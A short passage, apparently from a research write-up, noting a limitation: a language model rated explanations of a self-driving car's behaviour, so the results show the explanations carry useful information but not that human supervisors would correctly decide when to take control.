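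Another language model produced all these ratings and predictions. It may share the explainers' assumptions about how people drive, and it may judge plausible explanations as generously as the students did. The published version (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model as the evaluator. The results therefore suggest that the explanations contain useful information about the car, but not that a human supervisor would use it to decide correctly when to take the wheel.
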